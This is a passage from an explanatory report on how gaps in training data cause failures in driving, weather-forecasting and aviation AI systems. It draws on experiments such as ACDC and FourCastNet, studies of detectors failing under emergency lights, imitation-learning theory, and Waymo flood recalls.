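| Snow | 42.0 | 63.5 (rain) | 70.5 | 72.0 |

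Training on the matching condition raised the score by 23 to 34 points on the same test images. The images therefore contained information that the clear-weather network could not use, so lost signal can't explain that part of the failure.

But most of the recovery wasn't specific to the weather. Training on fog raised the fog score by 23 points, and training on rain alone raised it by 19.5. Rain and fog share some features, such as grey skies and low contrast. Night and fog have much less in common, yet training on 400 night images still raised the fog score by 12.8 points. The night images came from the same country, camera model and labelling process as the foggy ones, so part of the recovery probably came from adapting to ACDC itself.

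A more cautious measure of the weather's contribution is how much better a network performs when trained on the same condition rather than on the best alternative. The difference was 3.5 points for fog, 4.2 for rain, 7.0 for snow and 13.2 for night. These figures are probably too low, because training on rain also helps a network in fog. The gap in weather coverage therefore accounts for between 3.5 and 23 points in fog, and between 13 and 34 at night.

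The last column estimates how much information each condition removes from the image. Its scores include credit when the network leaves blank the pixels that annotators could not label correctly from the bad-weather image alone. This raised the score by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but by only 1.5 in rain and snow. The estimate is crude because people and networks don't necessarily fail on the same pixels, but it fits the expectation that darkness and fog remove more information than rain and snow.

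The low score for pedestrians in fog is the clearest sign that training has limits. After training on each condition, DeepLabv3+ scored 78.2 on people in snow, 70.8 in rain and 67.4 at night, but 53.5 in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the low score to distant people, who cover few pixels and lose contrast. Differences between the streets shown in each condition may also have contributed, but the result suggests that more foggy training data may not solve the whole problem.

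A strong score in clear weather was a poor guide to performance in bad weather. HRNet, a newer network, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 35.3 on ACDC, below the older RefineNet's 43.7. After training on all 1,600 ACDC training images, HRNet reached 75.0 and RefineNet 65.3. HRNet had the capacity to do much better in bad weather but had evidently fitted the clear-weather data too closely. Adding the bad-weather images didn't make it worse in clear weather, since a version trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

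The first 100 labelled images produced more than half of the total gain from training on 1,600. DeepLabv2, an earlier version of DeepLabv3+, scored 38.0 on ACDC without any training on it, 47.1 after training on 100 images, 49.3 after 200 and 55.3 after 1,600. Sakaridis and colleagues also tried eight methods that adapt a network using unlabelled bad-weather images. Most of them failed to improve on the clear-weather network, and the best scored 45.7, lower than the network trained on 100 labelled images. That is discouraging for developers who hope to avoid labelling, which took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

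For snow, the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) provides 75 driving sequences covering over 20 km of road, recorded in the Waterloo region of Ontario on three days in March 2018 and February 2019. An extension, CADC+, adds clear-weather sequences to compare with the snowy ones. A detector trained and tested on both could show the effect of snow without the change of country that complicates the comparison between BDD100K and ACDC.

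### Deleting strong cyclones from a weather model

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner experiment, in which researchers delete one kind of event from the training data, keep everything else about the model and the test the same, and see whether the model can still forecast it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the strongest tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

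The experiment used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, because the pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm gets stronger. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. They also made three comparison sets. One lacked a random quarter of the samples but kept all the strong cyclones, to check whether a smaller training set alone would cause a failure. The other two lacked strong cyclones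 only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

Together with the full data, this gave five training sets. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each, from different random starting values, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per training set.

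| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Storms intensify, but not quite enough |
| All, with a random quarter of other samples removed | About the same |
| None anywhere in the tropics | Storms stall near 980 hPa or weaken |
| None in the western Pacific | Western Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

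When the models trained without strong cyclones began a forecast a day before the storm's pressure reached 988 hPa, they had some skill for the first day. Then the intensification they predicted slowed dramatically near the limit of their training data. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed that limit, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the range of pressures in their training data.

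In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all 255 forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day later than it did. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones kept the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Forecasters relying on those models would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

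These models matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which aren't rare. A developer who compared average scores would have had no reason to prefer one training set over another.

The experiment also rules out explanations that the driving studies leave open, so the missing storms are the remaining explanation for the difference. All the models began from the same data, so lost signal can't explain it. The amount of training data can't explain it either, because removing a random quarter had no effect.

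### What carried over from one ocean to another

Training on strong cyclones from other regions partly made up for leaving out those in the western Pacific. Models trained this way still predicted that western Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 test storms there, they did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the input data implicitly encode location, so a network could have learned to expect strong cyclones in the Atlantic but not in the western Pacific.

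The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature differences between air masses, and their winds relate to pressure in another way. FourCastNet could apply examples from one place to another if the physics was similar, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones of the same kind.

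Developers often propose adding physical laws to a model to help it extrapolate, but the results also give reason for caution about that approach. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the surface, the wind around the centre roughly balances the pressure pulling inwards. FourCastNet's forecasts lacked this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The model trained on the full data still forecast intensity fairly well, so the missing balance isn't the main reason the other model failed.

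Sun and colleagues tested only one model, FourCastNet, and one type of event, mainly because training each of the 25 versions took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. The experiment is strong evidence that a gap in training data can cause this kind of failure, but FourCastNet is an early model, so the evidence about which current models would fail this way is much weaker.

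The AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, which supports the finding about location. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this event, using "translocation" to mean that a model applies what it learned from extremes in other regions. Global training data can therefore cover a kind of event that a particular city has never had before.

### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

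Deleting data and retraining takes a lot of computing, so other researchers look for real events that go beyond the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind over land broke the record for 1979 to 2017. They kept a separate record for each calendar month in each cell of a quarter-degree grid. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these come from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer independent events.

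Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the weather it predicts).

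The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, who co-wrote the study, described the result as a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

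Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them.

Suppose that a place with a record of 40°C has a 90% chance of reaching 34°C tomorrow and a 10% chance of reaching 44°C. The average is

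0.9 × 34 + 0.1 × 44 = 35°C.

A model trained on squared error would forecast 35°C and would never forecast a record on such days, even with the correct odds. A simulation that picked one outcome at random using those odds would forecast 44°C on a tenth of the days, giving the right number of records but mostly on the wrong days. A model that forecasts too few records, and makes them too mild, therefore does not prove a coverage gap.

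The objection doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors, though. On the days that reached 44°C, the average forecast would be off by 9 degrees. The random pick would be exactly right on a tenth of those days and off by 10 degrees on the rest, so its typical error would be slightly larger, at 9.5 degrees. HRES must therefore have done better than a random pick. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-breaking occasions, HRES was warmer than the average of a set of physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time, whereas a random pick would be warmer only about half the time. HRES either contained extra information about the coming heat or tended to forecast higher temperatures in general.

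Judging forecasts only on days when a heat record fell would favor models that tend to predict temperatures that are too warm, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES still performed better. This strengthens their evidence against the objection, but the evidence covers only AI models that produce a single average forecast.

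Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since many weather services apply one before issuing forecasts. The table below shows the results for heat records, and its first and last columns are for forecasts made three days ahead.

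| Ensemble | Improvement in forecasting whether a record occurs | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The improvement is in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). Both AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one on this score. They also forecast about the right number of records, while the physics-based ensemble forecast too few. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier.

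The statistical correction eliminated most of the complete misses, which suggests that the physics ensemble's main fault was a range that was too narrow and too cool. But the correction did this partly by forecasting too many records, and the AI ensembles were still better overall.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data, but the 2022 heat results contradict this. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local heat record is a much smaller gap in the training data than the one Sun and colleagues created by removing strong cyclones from the entire tropics. A temperature that is unprecedented in London in July can be ordinary in Madrid. The records also use a baseline that ends in 2017, so any model trained on later years may have learned from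 some of the new extremes.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones without removing strong storms from their training data. One of them, FGN, forecast the paths of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the European Centre's ensemble did. The advantage also held for the location of strong winds and low pressure, and for the two AI ensembles in operational use it was larger near cyclones than across the globe. This is good evidence that cyclones in general aren't a weak point for these models, but it doesn't show how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

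AI models have been worse at forecasting the intensity of tropical cyclones than their paths, and extra training data on these rare storms may have helped. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trains on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data. It forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model with a far finer grid, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it. The coarse atmospheric data evidently contained more information about intensity than earlier global models had used. To find out whether an ensemble can also forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, researchers would have to remove the strongest storms from that data, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

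## Experiments on emergencies

Emergencies can expose two coverage gaps. Some emergencies involve other people, and a system must recognise them from signs such as flashing lights, a crash scene or a police officer directing traffic. Others happen to the system itself, such as a skid, a near-collision or an equipment failure, and it must act correctly within seconds. Recognising an emergency depends mostly on perception, while responding to one depends mostly on planning, so researchers test them differently.

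### Flashing lights at night

Flashing emergency lights can make an object detector fail to detect the vehicle they are on. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested this after 16 reported crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers filmed a parked car through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the parked car's emergency lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran four public detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet) on every frame.

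With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4 in YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one frame SSD's score was 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame with the lights off. Driving software typically ignores detections below a set confidence, such as 0.5, so at those moments it would not detect the car.

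The fault also appeared with cameras other than Tesla's. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with footage from seven commercial driver-assistance systems and a smartphone. Two of the seven were built into cars that can steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision, and five were add-on devices with features such as lane-departure warnings. SSD's confidence again dropped below 0.4 when the lights were on.

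All four detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the lights in a laboratory. The team also compared 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue set of lights and seven from a red-and-blue set. Faster R-CNN detected the car with a confidence above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with the blue set, but its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames with the red-and-blue set.

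Many driving systems include a tracker, software that links detections across frames. None of the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried made up for the missed detections when a car disappeared for a fraction of a second and then returned.

Darkness was also necessary for the largest effects. The researchers filmed a car ten times at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded. Confidence stayed high in all four detectors when there was enough daylight or the emergency lights were off. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Neither darkness nor flashing lights alone lowered confidence much, so this edge case came from combining two ordinary conditions. But a confidence of 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so Faster R-CNN would still have detected the car in that test.

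Distance also affected Faster R-CNN, which did best at 10 metres and worse at 3 and 30. At 3 metres, the lights saturated the image. At 30 metres, their glare hid the car in the worst frames, which is lost signal rather than a coverage gap. The tests went no farther than 30 metres, so they don't show how well a detector would work at the distances that matter most on a fast road. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 78 metres to stop, assuming the same braking and half-second delay as in the earlier pedestrian example.

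The study also can't establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but no access to its detector, and they warn that the actual causes may differ from their findings. They didn't test the cars' radar or braking, and note that earlier reports named driver distraction as a primary cause. But the American road-safety regulator told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights.

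### Retraining with synthetic lights

Feldman and colleagues found few night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on. BDD100K has plenty of night driving but lacks such scenes, so the researchers added synthetic lights to about 27,500 of its darkest images in two ways. A simple script placed red or blue noise patterns at random positions. A generative network learned what the lights look like from about 1,000 frames of YouTube videos and added similar streaks to the images. Training this network also produced a denoiser, a network that removes the glare from an image.

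The proposed repair, Caracetamol, cleans each frame with the denoiser and passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on the synthetic lights. The original detector still processes the original frame, so the system keeps every detection that detector makes. The table shows average confidence on real YouTube footage of emergency vehicles, with retraining done on the images made by the script.

| Detector | Original | Denoiser only | Retraining only | Both |
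|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

With both parts in place, the share of detections with a confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100% for YOLOv3 and from 71% to 95% for Faster R-CNN, but only from 47% to 56% for SSD. The denoiser added about 5 milliseconds per frame on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

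Cleaning the image didn't help without retraining. Four existing methods for removing glare didn't help much either. The best of them gave Faster R-CNN an average confidence of 0.59, slightly lower than with no cleaning. Retraining alone raised that detector's confidence by 0.17 on the same footage, so the images must have contained information that the original detector wasn't using.

It is less clear whether the synthetic lights caused this gain. The original detectors had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while the retrained ones had also trained on thousands of ordinary road scenes from BDD100K. Some of the improvement may come from those road scenes, just as some of the gain from training on ACDC came from adapting to that dataset. The comparison doesn't include a detector retrained on BDD100K without added lights, which would have settled the question.

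The results for YOLOv3 are better evidence that the lights mattered. With the denoiser, it reached 0.71 after retraining on the script's images but only 0.48 after retraining on the generative network's. The road scenes were the same, so the difference must come from how the lights were added. The script's cruder lights also worked better for the other two detectors. Perhaps their random positions and shapes trained the detectors to handle more variety, though Feldman and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

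Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Retraining alone raised the share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.5 from 51% to 89%, but lowered the share above 0.7 from 33% to 1%, so whether it helped depends on the threshold. The evaluation also measured confidence on emergency vehicles but not false alarms, so a detector that became more confident about everything would have scored well.

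Emergency lights are also one of the simpler things to recognise. At a crash scene, a detector might find every person and vehicle correctly while the driving software fails to let an officer's raised hand override a green light. Philip Feldman's *Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations* (2020) gives the example of a hurricane evacuation, in which officials may direct traffic to use every available lane. A car that has never trained on such a scene could behave unpredictably even if its images were clear and it detected all the traffic around it.

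### Why good driving contains few recoveries

The simplest way to teach a system to drive is behaviour cloning, in which a network trains on recordings of an expert driver and learns to predict what the expert did in each situation. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each situation. But good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb or come close to a collision, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and better drivers provide even fewer.

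In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, around a track floating in space, by copying a human player. Training it on more laps by the same player didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to correct a mistake.

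The same thing happened in a Super Mario game. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the controller never learned what to do when Mario was right next to one, and he often got stuck.

The solution, a method called DAgger, was to let the partly trained controller drive while the expert indicated the correct action at each moment, including after the controller's mistakes. The controller then trained again on the old and new examples together. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. This is easy in a game, but on a real road it would mean letting a partly trained controller drive into dangerous situations.

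### How small errors compound

Small mistakes can add up quickly because each one changes what the policy encounters next. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a short version of the argument.

Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions and that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in any situation the expert would have reached. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is also wrong. A mistake at the first step has probability ε and spoils all T decisions. If the first step is right and the second wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε), the mistake spoils T − 1 decisions. Adding up all the possibilities gives the expected number of wrong decisions:

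Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

Since 1 − ε is at most 1, this is no more than

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell's general result has the same form. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

For example, take a policy that makes ten decisions per second and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 10-second drive and 0.2 in a 20-second one. If the first mistake made every later decision wrong, the averages would be 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the drive would nearly quadruple the number of wrong decisions.

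Ross and colleagues showed that if a policy can recover from its mistakes, so that each one adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. If each mistake added as much cost as five bad decisions, the extra cost in the 20-second drive would be at most 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, including those after a mistake, where recordings of good driving have a coverage gap.

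Later work shows that the shortfall doesn't have to grow quadratically. The bound above starts from a fixed error rate, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study how performance depends on the number of demonstrations. They prove that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to T if the policy uses the same parameters at every step and trains with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall once they put the scores on a common scale.

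The proof assumes that the network can match the expert exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, which human drivers don't. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts vary, although a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes removes it. They also expect that copying is often unstable in practice for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well. The T² bound therefore describes growth that can happen but won't necessarily happen in every system.

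### Training on synthetic mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to drive using about 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to 60 days at the wheel. The network received a map-like view from above, with other road users already marked, so it did not need to interpret camera images. It stopped at signs and followed lanes well, but could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it, even when there was room to pass.

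Some of the failures occurred because the network relied on the car's own recent path, which it received as input. In the recordings, the car was always slowing down before it stopped at a stop sign, so the network could learn to stop only if the car was already slowing. It would then never begin to slow when driving on its own. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples to force the network to respond to the sign.

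The researchers altered recorded drives to supply the missing examples of recovery. They shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the middle of a drive, turned it by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept these on purpose. They had added penalties for overlapping another object or leaving the road. The real recordings contained no collisions, so the penalties would have had little effect without such examples. Each altered example had a tenth of the weight of a real one in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

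The researchers then tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Returning to the lane after starting off-centre | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | never recovered | hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| With altered drives | recovered in the slower half of cases | hit it about half the time |
| With altered drives and penalties | recovered in the slower half of cases | hit it about half the time |
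| The same, with half the weight on copying | always recovered | hit it about half the time |
| The same, ignoring the expert in a random half of examples | always recovered | hit it in 10% of cases |

Synthetic mistakes gave the network some ability to recover, but it couldn't get past a parked car safely without the penalties as well, and without training in which the penalties sometimes counted for more than copying the expert. Even the best version twice tried too aggressively to get around a slow car after coming up behind it at high speed, and grazed the edge of the road.

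The samples are small, so even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Bansal and colleagues caution against treating the 10% collision rate as a measure of absolute performance, because in some variations the car approached so fast that even a perfect driver might not have avoided a crash. The differences between the five versions are more informative, because all of them faced the same situations.

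A test on recordings would have led to the wrong choice. On 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained only to copy the human driver predicted the driver's path more accurately than the best version did. It looked better because the test kept returning it to the driver's position, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes.

*ChauffeurNet*'s training data was easy to alter because its input was a drawing. A system that drives from camera images needs new images for every altered position. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) produces these images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene in three dimensions so that a computer can render it from other viewpoints. It starts with about 100,000 real driving scenes and moves the car up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways. Surrounding vehicles react to the car's new path.

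Since no human drove from these new positions, an automatic "pseudo-expert" has to show what to do next. Tian and colleagues tried two. The first searches a library of human drives for a manoeuvre that would return the car to its original route, and it produced 147,000 usable scenes. The second is a rule-based planner that uses the exact position of everything in the scene, and it produced 237,000. The planner drives less like a person but explores more, and its examples worked better for training.

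Adding the simulated scenes improved all three types of driving network tested. Scores rose by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult scenes and up to 2.9 points on a broader one. The score combines penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights with measures of progress, safety margin and comfort. Adding more simulated scenes kept helping even when the amount of real data stayed the same.

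The smaller gain, on the broader benchmark, may be the better guide to real driving because all 12,146 scenes in that benchmark are real. The difficult benchmark has 244 real scenes followed by 4,164 synthetic ones, which its creators also made with 3D Gaussian splatting. Networks trained on such images may have an advantage there simply because the synthetic scenes resemble their training data.

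*SimScale* also differs from *ChauffeurNet* by removing altered paths that hit something or leave the road. Its networks therefore train on many ways to recover from a poor position, but not on moments when a collision has become nearly unavoidable. In both projects, the car still responds normally to its controls. When a car skids on ice, turning the wheel no longer has its usual effect, so paths that assume normal grip can't train a network to handle the skid.

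### Scarce failures in aviation

Serious emergencies are rare in aviation, so there is little data for testing systems meant to prevent them. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025), in *AIRHILT*, point out that public datasets contain few safety-critical events. They built a simulator for software that warns pilots and air traffic controllers about conflicts between aircraft. Its six families of scenarios, three around airports and three en route, include misunderstood radio calls, procedural mistakes and hazards that someone has to spot by eye.

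Researchers can vary the visibility, radio noise, traffic and aircraft positions, then repeat the same case with different software. Human pilots and controllers can also take part. One airport scene is based on Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, whose runways cross. Conflicts on the ground are useful to test because existing collision-avoidance systems are designed not to give instructions at low altitude.

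Garib and colleagues used the simulator to test an assistant that transcribes radio calls, watches camera images and tracks the positions aircraft broadcast. In scenarios where two aircraft needed the same runway, it took an average of 7.7 seconds to give its first warning. A landing aircraft at 70 metres per second would cover about 540 metres in that time. Speech recognition took about 5.9 seconds and image recognition only 0.4, so transcription is the obvious part to improve. Speech recognition is usually scored by the share of words it gets wrong, which would not have revealed the delay.

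These are preliminary results from a few scenarios, and simulated radio calls may not sound like a frightened pilot's. Garib and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simulated and real incidents remains hard to close. Their scenarios cover conflicts between aircraft, vehicles and wildlife, but not failures of an aircraft's own equipment.

Equipment failures are even harder to record, because collecting examples would mean breaking many expensive aircraft or satellites. Philip Feldman proposes simulating the failures instead. His method begins with a simple, fast simulator whose output is too clean to resemble real sensor readings. One neural network learns from recordings of normal operation to turn this output into realistic signals, and another learns to add realistic noise. Engineers can then set the simulator to represent a fault, such as a clogged filter, and pass its output through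 both networks to get training data for a fault detector.

So far the evidence for this method is limited. The demonstration used simplified wave patterns instead of real satellite data, partly because the pandemic prevented access to better simulators, and it did not include training a fault detector on the signals it produced. Feldman also leaves open whether the networks would produce valid signals for failures outside the data they learned from. A network trained only on healthy equipment might add realism to a simulated engine failure by making it look more like normal operation, which would hide the signs a fault detector needs to learn.

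## What recalls, investigations and crash records show

Experiments can show that a gap in the training data causes failures, but only in the models and conditions that researchers choose. Deployment records cover what happened to systems in use on public roads. In the United States, they include crash reports, recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and NHTSA investigations into possible defects. These records are good evidence that a failure happened but usually poor evidence of its cause.

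### A car that detected a flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). No one was hurt.

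Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, all able to drive without a human at the wheel. The cars didn't have to go to a workshop because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restrictions, which it called an interim remedy.

Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank. The rest of the form shows that the car detected the water, so the case doesn't by itself show a gap in perception and looks more like a wrong decision. Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads. Stopping suddenly on a fast road is also dangerous, so the planning software may have incorrectly balanced the risk of a rear-end collision against the risk of entering water of unknown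 depth.

Perception may still have contributed. A car can detect water without measuring its depth, since cameras and lidar mostly record the surface. The Waymo car may also have detected the flood too late. With the braking and half-second delay assumed earlier, a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour, and more on a wet road. Waymo didn't report how far away the water was when the car detected it.

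A coverage gap could underlie any of these explanations. Software trained on very few floods might misjudge the depth of the water, or judge it correctly but choose the wrong response. To test this, engineers would need to examine the training data or retrain the software with more floods and see whether its behaviour changed, and a recall report doesn't require either.

In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo on 11 May that the company had not described the final remedy and must file an amended report. Waymo was still developing that remedy, and no amended report appears to have been made public by the end of November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the April measures as a software update, but the recall report lists only limits on where and when the cars drive, and mentions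 no change in how a car responds once it reaches deep water.

### Later floods and the opposite mistake

The restrictions did not keep Waymo's cars out of floods. In Atlanta in May, at least one car stalled with water near its headlights, and a robotaxi carrying a newspaper reporter drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, AccuWeather reported. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. These restrictions work only if the company can predict which roads will flood, which is difficult in a sudden downpour.

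Other cars stopped when they might have been able to continue. In early May, a Waymo blocked a street in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

The same thing happened in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when almost as much rain fell downtown in one day as the city normally gets in all of November. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another sat disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. The mayor counted at least five stranded Waymos, according to Infobae's *Una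 tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved her car out of the way.

Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it didn't pause service until around 11 a.m. It resumed the next day. It acted earlier before the next storm, suspending its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

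A car that can't tell shallow water from deep water risks either driving into water that is too deep or stopping unnecessarily. Suppose it meets 100 stretches of water, five of which are too deep to cross. If it drives into all of them, it gets into trouble five times. If it stops at all of them, it blocks 95 lanes it could have used. A more cautious setting would reduce the first kind of failure but increase the second, whereas a better estimate of depth would reduce both.

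The reports don't establish that Waymo caused the blockages by making its cars more cautious after San Antonio. The San Antonio car was on a faster road, and the software may always have treated water on slow city streets differently.

### Tesla's warnings in fog, glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog and airborne dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software to detect when this happens and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

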